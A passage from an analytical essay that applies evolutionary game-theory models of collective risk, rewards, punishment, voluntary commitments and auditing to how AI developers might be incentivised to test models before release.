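*A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published test of a cap. Its model used groups of eight with a threshold of six, required at least two members to fund the institution, and doubled their contributions. The risk at which half of the groups succeeded was 0.755 without an institution, 0.695 with a punishment fund, and 0.675 with a reward fund. It was lowest, at 0.640, when the members who funded the institution in each group voted on whether to reward or punish. Even with this vote, most players were free riders at risks below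 0.5.

With limited money, rewards still work slightly better than punishment when players fund the institution themselves, but they are no longer enough to get most groups over the threshold when risk is low.

### Paying for as long as testing is wanted

A reward has to go to everyone who complies, for as long as compliance is wanted, while a threat of punishment that everyone obeys costs only the monitoring. AI developers would have to be rewarded again for every new model.

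The cost-minimising policy that Duong and colleagues studied uses whichever tool is cheaper at each step. The formulas imply that this mixture costs about a quarter as much as rewards alone in a population of 50, and a little under half as much in a population of five. These figures assume that players respond strongly to payoffs, that each incentive is larger than the net cost of contributing, and that the two tools are equally efficient. They probably understate the saving, because the calculation stops once everyone behaves the same way and so omits the rewards that a population of contributors would go on collecting.

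In a population of five, rewards would be the cheaper tool throughout only if they were at least four times as efficient as punishment. That is conceivable for AI developers. A government that already buys models may be able to favour tested ones at little extra cost, while a fine might take years of litigation to collect.

Sasaki and Uchida answer the cost objection differently, by suggesting that rewards may be needed only for a while. In their model, a voluntary reward fund starts among free riders and spreads. Contributors who don't pay into the fund then displace those who do, and the fund dies out. If the shared risk is high enough, however, many players keep contributing without it. Their main example has the same group size, threshold and cost as the five-firm game, so contributions outlast the fund only if the risk is above about 0.27. At lower risks, free riders can return, a new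 fund starts, and the cycle may repeat indefinitely. A temporary subsidy for testing would therefore make sense only if firms feared a shared loss.

Threats may also cost more than the objection assumes. Dong, Sasaki and Zhang (2019), in *The competitive advantage of institutional reward*, treat a punishing institution's budget as spent even if it punishes nobody, much like the upkeep of a police force. Every player pays a compulsory fee, which only a rewarding institution returns to contributors. They compare the institutions by players' average payoffs rather than by how many players contribute.

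In their example, groups of four play the coin game described earlier. With a fee just above 0.5, either rewards or punishment will get everyone to contribute, but each player's net gain is 1 under rewards and only about 0.5 under punishment. If everyone is contributing at the start, punishment can keep them contributing with a fee of just over 0.125, and each player then gains about 0.87. For fees between 0.125 and 0.5, the right mixture of reward and punishment gives the highest payoff.

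Mistakes strengthen the case for rewards. When players chose at random 10% of the time, rewards gave the highest average payoff at every budget that Dong and colleagues examined. Some players were always free riding by mistake, so an institution that punished free riders was always imposing losses. When players chose at random only 1% of the time, punishment or a mixture of punishment and rewards gave a higher average payoff than rewards alone at intermediate budgets.

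Average payoff is an incomplete measure for AI developers because it leaves out the public. When errors were frequent and the budget was large, punishment still produced more contributors than rewards did, even though the players were worse off. A government that cared more about preventing accidents than about developers' profits might still choose punishment.

### Leaving the fund to others

A firm that tests its own models may still prefer that others pay for the rewards. This second-order free riding is less damaging than one might expect in Sun and colleagues' model, because a single executor can sustain a group's institution. It is widespread in Garrido and colleagues' model. At a risk of 0.8, their population of 70 tends towards a state with 52 players who contribute but pay nothing to the institution, 13 who pay for it and 5 free riders. The 13 are enough to maintain incentives in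 some groups.

*Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) shows how rewards can help punishment get established. In its model, members of a very large population can pay into a reward fund or a punishment fund. A reward fund can get started on its own, but a punishment fund cannot. If the reward fund pays a bonus to supporters of punishment, they multiply and eventually replace the rewarders, until everyone pays for punishment. This outcome lasts because the punishment fund also fines people who contribute to the public good but not to the fund. Without those fines, supporters of punishment lose out to contributors who save the fee, and the population goes through repeated cycles.

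The comparison by Sun and colleagues therefore seems to put punishment at somewhat of a disadvantage, since their executors can fine free riders but not contributors who leave the fee to others. An industry body that could expel members for not paying their dues would be closer to the model by Sasaki and colleagues. Rewards would still help start such a body.

An outside institution could instead subsidise the players who enforce the rules. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each playing a two-person game with four neighbours. Some players rewarded contributors or punished free riders at their own expense. Paying ordinary contributors worked no better than having no institution, while paying those who rewarded or punished others raised the level of contribution. Paying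 punishers raised it most, but paying rewarders gave the players a higher total payoff.

Paying ordinary contributors may have worked poorly because the payment was too small. It was worth 1 per game, while a player could gain 2 by free riding on a contributor. Paying firms to test might still work, but the simulations suggest that rewarding firms that help check others, for instance by funding shared evaluations, could be more effective than spreading the same money over everyone who tests. However, free riders survived under every policy.

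Reputation can give someone a selfish reason to give rewards. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* (Pal and Hilbe, 2022) begins with a game between two players. The first can help the second at a cost, and the second can then reward the first, also at a cost. Without reputation, the second player has no reason to give a reward once it has received the help, so the first has no reason to help. But if the first player is likely enough to know in advance whether the second rewards help, rewarding attracts enough help to outweigh its cost. The chance of knowing has to exceed the cost of giving the reward divided by the value of the help. These were 1 and 4 in the main simulations, so the chance had to be above 25%.

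A large customer that wants safe models is in a similar position to the second player. If it announces in advance that it will pay extra for properly tested models, developers can take that into account when they decide how much to test. The announcement is only worth making if developers believe it and the customer gains more from the testing than it pays in higher prices.

When several players can give rewards, each may again leave this to the others. Pal and Hilbe examine groups of four in which contributing has a net cost of 0.5 and every player can reward every contributor. If each reward is worth 0.2, a player needs rewards from all three others to make contributing worthwhile, so anyone known to have stopped rewarding loses the others' contributions. If each reward is worth 0.4, two rewarders are enough, so one player can stop rewarding without losing those contributions. Larger rewards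 therefore make it easier to free ride on other players' rewarding. Cooperation can still survive when players try out new behaviour fairly often. Rewarders and non-rewarders then coexist, because rewarders are more likely to be in groups where people contribute.

### Rewards for token tests

Firms might also collect the reward by only pretending to test, a possibility that the model by Sun and colleagues excludes. Suppose the reward is 0.3, a real test costs 0.1, and a token test costs 0.01 and always passes for a real one. A firm would then gain 0.20 from a real test and 0.29 from a token one. Token tests would spread, and every group might appear to meet the threshold when none did.

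Checks can prevent this if they are good enough. Let R be the reward, c the cost of a real test, t the cost of a token one and s the probability that the payer detects a token test and withholds the reward. Leaving aside the shared risk, a firm does better with a real test than with a token one if

s × R > c − t.

With the same figures, the payer has to detect more than 30% of token tests. If the reward were only 0.13, the payer would have to detect about 69%. A larger reward helps because a firm caught with a token test has more to lose. A fine for false claims would have the same effect, and the institution would have to impose it only on firms it caught.

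Fining firms that don't test has the same problem, since a firm can use a token test to avoid a fine as easily as to earn a reward. The condition is the same, with the size of the fine in place of R. Poor checks are therefore a reason to doubt fines as much as rewards.

The payer may also want to give some rewards even when they haven't been earned. Pal and Hilbe consider rewards that benefit the giver as well as the receiver. Withholding such a reward hurts the giver too, so it amounts to a costly punishment. With these rewards, their model also has stable outcomes in which players reward others who did not help. Reputation mostly prevented this in their simulations. When players were likely enough to learn in advance how others gave out rewards, nearly all came to reward only those who helped. A government contract for AI models could be a reward of this kind. An agency that badly wants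 the most capable model may buy it without a proper test, and developers who expect that have little reason to delay release for testing.

### What rewards alone would require

Rewards alone can keep developers testing only if somebody is willing to keep paying for them. A fund that only recycles the developers' own fees is unlikely to be enough, because these models need rewards worth several times the money paid in. A government, insurers or large customers could supply the difference. Rewards that are worth much more to a developer than they cost to give, such as faster approval for a government contract, could also do so. The payments would have to continue with every release, unless the developers feared a shared accident enough to keep testing without them.

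The reward for each release also has to exceed what the developer loses by testing, including profits lost to the delay and any fee for the fund. If a month's delay costs a company $50 million, a prize of $5 million will rarely change its decision. But a company needs no reward if its test would bring the total to the number needed to avert a shared loss, as with the third tester in the five-firm example.

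Finally, the payer has to be able to tell real testing from token testing often enough that a token test isn't worth the risk. Token tests are tempting because they avoid most of the delay. If the payer can't tell the difference at all, no reward is large enough to produce real testing, and raising it only makes token tests more profitable.

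## What changes when there are only a few unequal firms

The models discussed so far draw small groups from a larger population. Góis and colleagues draw groups of ten from 50 players, and Sun and colleagues draw groups of four from 100. Some groups avoid the shared loss while others suffer it, and players can copy people in groups that did better. The frontier developers have no other groups to learn from. If a serious accident would set back the whole industry, they form a single group and share one outcome. This changes how large the incentives have to be and removes some of the differences between reward and punishment.

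### One group with one outcome

In a very large population, contributors earn B × (r × P − c) more than non-contributors on average, where P is the chance that a player's contribution is decisive. For a population of Z players in groups of N, the formulas of Góis and colleagues give a difference of

B × (r × P × (Z − N)/(Z − 1) − c).

The extra fraction is the probability that a given contributor and a given non-contributor are in different groups. If they are in the same group, they face the same outcome and the contributor earns cB less. The fraction is 0.97 in Sun and colleagues' population and 0.82 in Góis and colleagues'. For five firms in one group it is 0, so the comparison does not depend on the risk r.

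Firms that copy higher-earning rivals therefore tend to stop testing, however great the danger. In the earlier five-firm example with three testers, each tester expects a payoff of 0.9 and each of the others expects 1.0. A tester that copies one of the others stops testing, which leaves two testers and brings back the shared risk. The two remaining testers now expect 0.4 while the rest expect 0.5, so those two tend to stop as well.

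This depends on all five firms sharing the loss equally. If part of it falls only on careless firms, copying favours testing once that part exceeds the cost of the test.

### How large the incentives have to be

Góis and colleagues did not analyse a population as small as five firms, but their incentive formulas apply to it directly. The institution has a budget of 5δ. If k firms test, the reward is 5δ/k for each of them, and the punishment is 5δ/(5 − k) for each of the others. Testing costs 0.1, so copying favours testing only if the reward or punishment per firm is above 0.1.

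A firm that picks its best response expects a reward of 5δ/(k + 1), because it would share the pot with the k firms already testing. The table shows the budget per firm, δ, above which one more firm would start testing, leaving aside the shared loss.

| Firms already testing | Reward, firms copy | Reward, firms choose best response | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no one to copy | 0.02 | 0.10 (best response only) |
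| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If firms copy one another, getting from one tester to five takes a budget above 0.08 with rewards alone, because the last firm is the most expensive to attract. Punishment alone takes the same budget, because the second firm is the most expensive to attract. Using rewards while one or two firms test, then punishment once three or four do, takes only 0.04. No policy works when nobody tests, because there is no tester to copy, so one firm has to start by chance or for its own reasons.

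The budget of 0.025 that Góis and colleagues use would be too small here under any of these policies. Rewards would attract a second firm but not a third, and punishment would attract a fifth but not a fourth.

If firms choose best responses, the shared loss matters only for the firm whose test would complete the threshold, which tests without any incentive provided that r is above c. When M is between 2 and 4, that firm is neither the first nor the fifth, so the figures for those two stages do not change. Getting the first firm to test takes 0.02 by reward and 0.10 by punishment, while keeping all five testing takes 0.10 by reward and 0.02 by punishment. The advice to reward first and punish later therefore still holds in an industry of five, whichever way the firms decide.

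Rewards only have to bring in all but one of the M testers, because the last one joins without a reward. This takes a budget of 0.02 if M is 2, 0.04 if M is 3 and 0.06 if M is 4. Exactly M firms then test, and each is decisive, so none gains by quitting even if the rewards stop. A temporary reward could therefore be enough, as long as everyone knows M and the firms do share the loss.

Getting all five firms to test by rewarding first and then punishing takes an incentive of 0.04 when M is 3. It takes 0.06 when M is 2 or 4, because the third firm's test then doesn't determine whether the group reaches M, and the incentive has to cover the test's whole cost. With M = 3, an institution that switches to punishment too early may leave the group stuck with one tester. One that switches too late may fail to attract the fourth firm, but the group still has the three testers it needs. This supports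 the advice to err towards switching late.

Firms that think further ahead may still hold back, since each would rather let three others test. With a pot of 0.2, or δ = 0.04, each of three testers gets about 0.07, which doesn't quite cover the cost of 0.1. A pot of 0.3 would make testers and non-testers equally well off, so no firm would have a reason to wait for others to go first.

### Do developers copy or calculate?

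When there are only a few AI developers, each can probably tell when its own test is decisive, so best response seems to describe them better than imitation does. A developer can read its rivals' safety reports, hire their former employees and talk to them. It can work out that skipping tests saves money without first watching a rival prosper. It can also see that rivals who skip tests might stop prospering if it skipped its own.

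But that calculation requires an estimate of M, the number of careful developers needed to prevent an industry-wide accident, which nobody knows. A company without a good estimate may copy successful competitors instead. Copying seems more plausible for details, such as how many weeks to give outside evaluators, than for the decision to test at all.

Even a firm that calculates perfectly may behave like one that copies if it cares mostly about being ahead. A loss that hits all five firms equally doesn't change their ranking. Suppose a firm values its own payoff minus λ times the average payoff of its rivals. If its test is decisive, it gains r − c, but each rival gains r, so testing is worthwhile only if

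r × (1 − λ) > c.

With r = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the firm tests if λ is below 0.8. If λ is 1, so that only its lead matters, it never tests without an incentive. Developers compete for customers, staff and investors, but most would also suffer badly from an industry-wide setback, so their λ is probably between 0 and 1. It may rise when they think one company will take most of the market.

### Chance in a small industry

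Random switches matter more in a small population because each one changes the share of testers more. Suppose there are no incentives, testing always costs a firm 0.1 more than not testing, and firms copy one another as loosely as Góis and colleagues assume. A lone tester among five firms has about a 1 in 17 chance of being copied until all five test. In a population of 50, the chance is about 1 in 110 billion.

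Chance can also undo testing. If one of five testing firms stops testing, there is a 43% chance that the other four eventually stop too. The next table gives the long-run share of time that at least three of the five firms test, using the same intensity of selection (β = 5) and rate of random exploration (1%) as Góis and colleagues.

| Policy | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No incentives | 15% | 15% |
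| Reward only | 35% | 62% |
| Punishment only | 35% | 63% |
| Reward, then punishment | 46% | 81% |

Reward and punishment do about equally well, and the danger doesn't affect any of these figures. The figures depend heavily on how loosely firms copy. If β were ten times as large, five firms without incentives would have three or more testers less than 0.01% of the time.

In the population of 50 that Santos and Pacheco studied, a high risk kept contributions up once chance had pushed the number of contributors past the start-up barrier. Nothing similar sustains testing among five firms that copy one another. Once all five test, they continue for a while only because there is no non-tester to copy.

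### Small groups and local institutions

Santos and Pacheco also varied the group size from 4 to 48 players in a population of 50. They found that contributing was most common in small groups, though the effect was weaker when the threshold was half the group than when it stayed at two contributors. They recommend agreements within groups that are "small compared with the population at risk".

Having only five firms does not by itself make cooperation easy. In groups of 48 from a population of 50, two players are in different groups only 2 times in 49. Santos and Pacheco set the cost of contributing at a tenth of the risk, so contributors in such large groups earn less than non-contributors whatever the rest of the population does. Some of the advantage of small groups in their model therefore comes from having many groups, and a single group of five firms has the same problem as the group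 of 48.

People may also cooperate more in small groups for other reasons. In *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size in collective-risk climate dilemmas*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016) had students play a game in groups of two, five or ten. A group reached its target if its players contributed an average of ten units each over ten rounds. Without fines, players contributed about 7.6 units in pairs and 4.8 in groups of five, which was only a little more than the 4.0 in groups of ten.

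A similar caution applies to local institutions. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) studied an earlier form of Sun and colleagues' model, in which the institutions could only punish. In one version, each group had its own institution, which a single payer could set up. In the other, one institution covered the whole population and needed 25 payers.

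At a risk of 0.2, 56.6% of groups succeeded with local institutions, but only 0.05% did with a single institution. The single institution did nothing until 25 people paid its fee. If that many happened to pay, free riders soon disappeared, but contributors who didn't pay the fee then displaced those who did, and the institution collapsed. Local institutions could survive in some groups even when few people in the whole population paid. At a risk of 0.5, 97.6% of groups succeeded with local institutions and 95.3% with the single one.

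Vasconcelos and colleagues note that local institutions and a single institution become the same as the group grows to include everyone, so five firms that share one outcome have no separate local option to prefer. The poor result for the single institution also doesn't apply here, because one or two firms could set it up instead of 25 players. Several regulators might still be useful, for example in making up for one another's mistakes, but they would all oversee the same group.

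Putting all the firms in a single group also changes how reward compares with punishment in Sun and colleagues' model, where executors contribute and pay for the incentives. Suppose that one of five firms becomes an executor while the rest free-ride. The payoffs are the same as for a lone executor in a group of four, but no free rider can escape the fine by being in another group. The executor therefore earns 0.17 more than each rival under either policy, and firms that copy the better earner would become executors too. But a firm that maximizes its own payoff given what the others do would set up only the reward fund, because punishing its rivals would leave it worse off than doing nothing.

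The two accounts also differ on whether the fund lasts. If firms copy each other, both reward and punishment funds shrink, because an executor, who pays the fee, always earns less than a contributor in the same group who doesn't. If firms calculate, the last one still paying will keep a reward fund going to protect its own reward, but it has no such reason to fund punishment once everyone contributes. The advantage of pure reward therefore carries over to five firms if they calculate, but not if they copy.

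### Unequal connections and influence

Developers also differ in how many others they compete with and how closely others watch them. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated AI races on networks, where players compete with and copy only those they are linked to. Careless players develop faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Safe players do not share that loss, unlike in the collective-risk game.

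They compared a well-mixed population of 100, a grid of 1,024 players with four neighbours each, and networks of 1,000 players in which a few hubs had many links and most players few. The grid gave nearly the same results as the well-mixed population. When a large prize was close and safety was better for society, the uneven networks produced much less unsafe development, but regulation was still needed. When the prize was far off, they produced more fast development where that was better for society, which reduced the need to intervene against excessive caution. Occasionally they produced more unsafe development where it was harmful.

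These effects came largely from how the model adds up payoffs. A hub takes part in more races than other players, so it can earn more in total, and others copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's payoff by its number of links, the results were close to those for even networks. The finding's relevance to AI therefore depends on whether well-connected companies earn more because of their connections.

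Santos and Pacheco found a related effect in the collective-risk game, with 500 players on an uneven network and an average group size of seven. Hubs were at the centre of large groups, where a fixed threshold of three was easy to reach. Contributors at the hubs did well, and players in smaller groups copied them. At high risk, uneven links mainly raised the level at which contributions settled.

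Neither result applies directly to five firms. If all five compete with each other, each has four links, so none is better connected than the others. In the collective-risk game, all five firms also face the same outcome, so a hub cannot show the others the benefits of belonging to a successful group.

Players committed to safety may be more relevant. Cimpeanu and colleagues made some players always develop safely, starting with the best-connected ones, or hubs. When the prize was close and safety was better for society, committed hubs sharply reduced unsafe development among the others. When the prize was far off, committing only the largest hub was usually enough to make everyone develop safely. That could be harmful, because faster development would have been better for society in some of these cases. Giving the committed hubs extra money or speed made very little difference.

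One firm that always tests can also make a large difference in the five-firm model. If the other four copy as loosely as before, the share of time in which at least three firms test rises from 15% to 83% without any incentives, because the group can no longer get stuck with no tester to copy. If β were ten times as large, however, that share would be below 1%, because the others would hardly ever copy a firm that earned less.

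Influence matters even more if the other four firms respond only to what the leader does. With β at 5, each follower would test about 97% of the time if the leader always tested, and less than 2% of the time if it never did. Persuading the leader would then be more effective than any general incentive. Among firms that calculate, a committed tester has a smaller effect because it only reduces the number of other testers needed by one. If M is 2, this makes the next firm's test decisive.

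### Unequal size

A firm's size affects whether it responds to an incentive. Suppose the five firms have stakes of 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and testing costs each of them a tenth of its stake. If M is 3 and firms choose best responses, a reward budget above 0.02 per firm gets the two smallest to test, and one of the larger firms becomes the third. That is half the budget needed when the firms had equal stakes.

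But this saving may be misleading, because the largest firm could go on releasing untested models, which may well be the most capable and dangerous ones. Getting it to test as the fourth firm would take a reward budget above 0.16. Punishment works better because a firm that is alone in not testing bears the whole penalty. A punishment budget just above 0.04 would be enough to bring in the remaining medium-sized firm and then the largest. An institution could also make rewards and fines proportional to a firm's size, so that the largest firm had as much reason to respond as the smallest.

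*Cooperation Dynamics of Polycentric Climate Governance* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2015) models rich and poor players who may tend to copy others in their own wealth group. A similar division among AI developers could weaken a leader's influence, because smaller companies might dismiss a long testing programme as something only a rich rival can afford, and copy one another instead.

### Rewards among firms that do not test

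So far, only testers have received rewards. But firms that skip tests can also reward each other, for example by sharing data or giving each other business, which researchers call antisocial rewarding. *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations* (dos Santos and Peña, 2017) models groups in which contributors and non-contributors each have their own reward fund. Each player pays 1 into its fund and gets a fixed benefit back if at least one other group member is of the same type.

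In a large well-mixed population, contributors can take over only if they start as more than half of it. Larger rewards lower the required share towards half but never below it, because the more common type is more likely to find partners. Rewards therefore help whichever behaviour is already established.

An earlier simulation by Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc had suggested that contributors could prevail if players interacted mainly with their neighbours. dos Santos and Peña found that whether this helps depends on the size of the rewards. In one example with groups of five, contributors had to make up about 53% of a well-mixed population at the start to prevail, but only 25% on a grid. In another, where the rewards were much larger than the benefits of the public good, the grid raised the required share slightly, from 61% to 63%. Simulations with 400 players agreed with these predictions.

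The grid doesn't apply to five firms that all deal with one another, but they face the same basic problem. In this model, a non-contributor in a single group of five keeps its reward as long as one other member also doesn't contribute. A firm that picks its best response therefore contributes only if the other four already do and the reward is large enough. Two firms that skip their tests and reward each other could continue indefinitely, even if the other three rewarded one another just as generously.

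dos Santos and Peña point to two remedies, which are to make rewards depend on producing the public good or to let contributors reward each other more effectively. A government or large customer that pays only for tested models would do the former. An industry club would be less reliable, because firms that don't test could form a club of their own.

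## Evolutionary models of AI races with rewards and sanctions

In the collective-risk game, a firm that skips its tests saves the cost of testing. In a race, it may also beat its more careful rivals to market. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and several co-authors have studied this temptation in a series of evolutionary models. They find that penalties can discourage careless development but can also hold back fast development where it was worth the risk, which they call over-regulation. In much of their later work, they look for incentives that avoid over-regulation.

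### The race game

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model two firms racing to complete W development steps. A safe firm moves at speed 1 and pays a cost c each round. An unsafe firm avoids this cost and moves at speed s > 1. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), an overview of this work, describes the unsafe choice as skipping some tests to move faster, so the model fits safety testing before release fairly well.

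The first firm to finish wins a prize B, and firms that finish together share it. (In the collective-risk game, B stood for a player's endowment.) Firms also earn a little in each round. A firm that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p_r, while a firm that is always safe runs no risk.

If the race is short and the prize is large, costs and earnings other than the prize hardly matter. The model measures payoffs per round, and an unsafe winner finishes in W/s rounds, so it earns s times as much per round as a safe winner. The table includes only the prize, worth 100 per round at the safe speed, and sets s at 1.5.

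| A firm's expected payoff per round | p_r = 0.2 | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, with a safe rival | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Safe, with an unsafe rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe, with a safe rival | 120 | 60 | 15 |
| Unsafe, with an unsafe rival | 60 | 30 | 7.5 |

Two safe firms get B/2W each, and two unsafe firms get (1 − p_r)sB/2W each. Firms are therefore better off if all are safe when

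p_r > 1 − 1/s.

To find out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues pair firms at random from a population of 100 and let them copy higher earners. In a large population, safe behaviour takes over more easily than unsafe behaviour if it earns more when half the firms are safe. A safe firm then meets a safe rival half the time and otherwise gets nothing, while an unsafe firm wins outright half the time and shares the prize half the time. Safe behaviour earns more if B/2W is greater than (1 − p_r) × 3sB/2W, which simplifies to

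p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two risk boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Firms are better off if all are safe when the risk is above 0.78, and if all are unsafe when it is below 0.33. In both ranges, copying leads them to the better outcome. It leads them to the outcome that is worse for them only between the two boundaries, in the dilemma zone. At a risk of 0.6, for example, two safe firms get 50 each and two unsafe firms get 30, but an unsafe firm with a safe rival gets 60.

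For firms that pick best responses, the dilemma changes at a risk of 0.67, or 1 − 1/(2s). Below that level, a firm does better to be unsafe whatever its rival does. Above it, a firm does better to match its rival, so two unsafe firms could both stay unsafe. This could happen even at risks above 0.78, where firms that copy others would probably become safe.

The earlier five-firm example suggested that firms would test willingly if a setback hit only the careless firm and the risk exceeded the cost of the test. In the race, a setback also hits only the careless firm, but that is no longer enough to make firms test, because being careful means losing the prize.

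### When is safety over-regulation?

Over-regulation in these models means making firms develop safely when the risk is below the lower boundary. This low-risk zone exists partly because the model counts payoffs per round, as if a firm that finished early could immediately start another equally valuable race. If firms cared only about the total prize, two unsafe firms would expect (1 − p_r)B/2 each. Ignoring the cost of safety work, that is less than two safe firms would each get at any level of risk, so the low-risk zone would practically disappear.

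Han and colleagues also define social welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out the public. If the harm to the public from a disaster equaled the value of the prize, the lower boundary would fall from 0.33 to 0.17. If the harm were ten times that value, the boundary would be 0.03.

The over-regulation zone is also smaller when safety causes less delay. Suppose a careful release takes six months, including one month of testing. Skipping the test makes a firm 1.2 times as fast, which puts the dilemma zone's boundaries at 0.17 and 0.72. Even a tiny speed advantage would leave the upper boundary at 0.67, because a firm that finishes slightly earlier still takes the whole prize. For testing before release, the dilemma zone therefore seems a more serious concern than over-regulation, if being first matters as much as the model assumes.

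In very long races, where the income along the way matters more than the prize, Han and colleagues find the opposite problem. Firms can be safer than is good for them, and the paper recommends encouraging risk-taking in some cases. In its main example, the boundary for these cases is a risk of 0.5 if nobody monitors the firms. That figure assumes safety work costs half of a firm's income; if it cost a twentieth, the boundary would be 0.05. Frontier developers sell one model while they build the next, so they are probably somewhere between the short race and the long one.

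### Slowing rivals down or helping them along

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a short race in which safe firms can influence the speed of others. A punisher slows its rival in the round after the rival makes an unsafe move, and a rewarder speeds its rival up after a safe one. Both give up some of their own speed to do this.

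Punishment can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. With s = 1.5, the paper's payoff formulas imply that taking 0.5 off both firms' speeds lowers the upper boundary of the dilemma zone from 0.78 to about 0.72. Taking off 1.125 lowers it to about 0.56, although the punisher then stops making progress. If the punishment stops both firms, the dilemma zone disappears. An unsafe firm then gets nothing from a race against a punisher, so the outcome depends on how well each type does against its own kind, and in the dilemma zone safe pairs do better.

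This differs from ordinary public-goods games, where Han and colleagues note that punishment must hurt the target much more than it hurts the punisher. But the effect doesn't last, because punishers can gradually disappear once nobody is left to punish, as in Sun and colleagues' model.

Over-regulation arises when punishment slows the punisher a little and the unsafe firm a lot. Suppose a punisher reduces its own speed from 1.0 to 0.7 to reduce an unsafe rival's from 1.5 to 0.5. The punisher now wins the race. In an evenly mixed population, punishers then have the advantage over unsafe firms even if unsafe development carries no risk.

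Unlike a sanction, a reward helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the rewarder loses. If each of two rewarders gives up 0.5 to add 1.0 to the other's speed, both move at 1.5, as fast as unsafe firms, and the upper boundary falls to 0.67. However, a safe firm that accepts help without returning it beats the rewarder to the prize. Rewarders therefore stay rare, but they help safe behaviour get started by displacing unsafe firms before other safe firms displace the rewarders.

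In the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues found punishment at least as effective as reward, except when rewards slowed the giver substantially but sped up the recipient by much more. When both tools were available, punishers outcompeted rewarders because they accepted rewards without giving any. Sun and colleagues found the reverse in their model, where executors received a share of the rewards they funded.

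Rewards did no harm in the low-risk zone, partly because they were weak. Ordinary safe firms displaced the firms that gave rewards, and unsafe firms then displaced the ordinary safe ones. But these rewards also make safe development faster. If an institution could make careful firms as fast as careless ones, developers would lose nothing by being careful, whatever the risk, though the benefit might not justify the institution's spending. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high.

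### What firms could actually do

Han and colleagues suggest that firms could slow a careless rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to work with it. Firms could help a careful rival by sharing knowledge or staff. A developer with its own data centres could also reserve computing power for laboratories that do safety testing, or decline to rent it to those that don't.

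A report to the press is probably closest to the easy, effective punishment that causes over-regulation, because it takes little effort and could delay a rival by months. A false but believable accusation would also work against a careful rival, whereas firms in the model can punish only real carelessness. Refusing to collaborate is less open to this abuse because the firm that refuses loses something too, but it has little effect on a rival that can get the same help elsewhere.

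Shared test methods are a promising form of reward, since sharing them may barely slow the firm that developed them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, mentions shared evaluation platforms and joint red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, but leaves open how these affect firms' willingness to invest in risky abilities. If shared tests save every firm a month, including firms that would have skipped testing, they don't change who wins. To work as a reward, they have to save more time for firms that test than for firms that don't.

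### Punishing only broken promises

Plain penalties are difficult to use because a regulator has to know whether the risk is high enough to justify them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes leaving that judgement to the firms. Before a race, two firms can agree to develop safely, and the agreement holds only if both accept it. A firm is punished only if it accepts the agreement and then breaks it, so one that openly refuses can be unsafe without penalty.

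The firms in the model follow one of five strategies:

- accept the agreement, keep it and punish a partner that breaks it;
- accept and keep it but leave the punishing to others;
- accept it and cheat;
- refuse it and be unsafe;
- refuse it but be safe anyway.

Firms of the first two types behave unsafely if their rival refuses to sign. With 100 firms paired at random, firms that openly refused to sign prevailed at low risk, firms that kept and enforced agreements prevailed in much of the dilemma zone, and firms that were safe without an agreement prevailed at high risk. Safe behaviour was therefore common roughly where it made developers better off. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

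In the first table, at a risk of 0.6, two firms that keep an agreement get 50 each, while a firm that refuses one gets 30 because its rival then cuts corners too. At a risk of 0.2, keeping an agreement still brings 50 but refusing brings 60, so firms refuse. At the higher risk, firms sign because their rivals won't be careful if they refuse, so the punishment only has to deter cheating.

Relying on both firms to sign an agreement is an uncomfortable basis for safety, since a single refusal makes both unsafe. The firms judge the risk by their own losses, so they would refuse to sign when the danger fell mainly on the public. Han and colleagues also found that some cheats survived when punishment was inefficient.

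Cheating is more tempting with five firms, a case the paper doesn't analyse. At a risk of 0.6, a cheat in a pair raises its payoff from 50 to 60. In a group of five, each firm gets 20 if all keep the agreement, and a lone cheat still gets 60. A promise among five developers would therefore need much stronger enforcement than a promise between two. (Developers have made some voluntary commitments of this kind, though with weaker enforcement than the model assumes.)

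### Paying auditors to look carefully

Outside auditors could do some of this enforcement, but a poor audit can cost less than a good one and please the company more. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Both eyes open*, add auditors to the race game and ask how a government should pay them if it can't tell good audits from bad. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. In the main example, a high-quality auditor has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company but earns 1 less than a low-quality auditor, which never catches one. Companies know their auditor's quality before deciding whether to be safe. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the safe speed.

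The obvious scheme is to pay auditors for each unsafe company they catch, which Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) called a bounty in an earlier version of the paper. Their alternative, vigilant incentives, is to pay every auditor but take the money back if the government discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table applies the paper's formulas with a payment of 1.2.

| What companies do | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Vigilant: good auditor | Vigilant: poor auditor |
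|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

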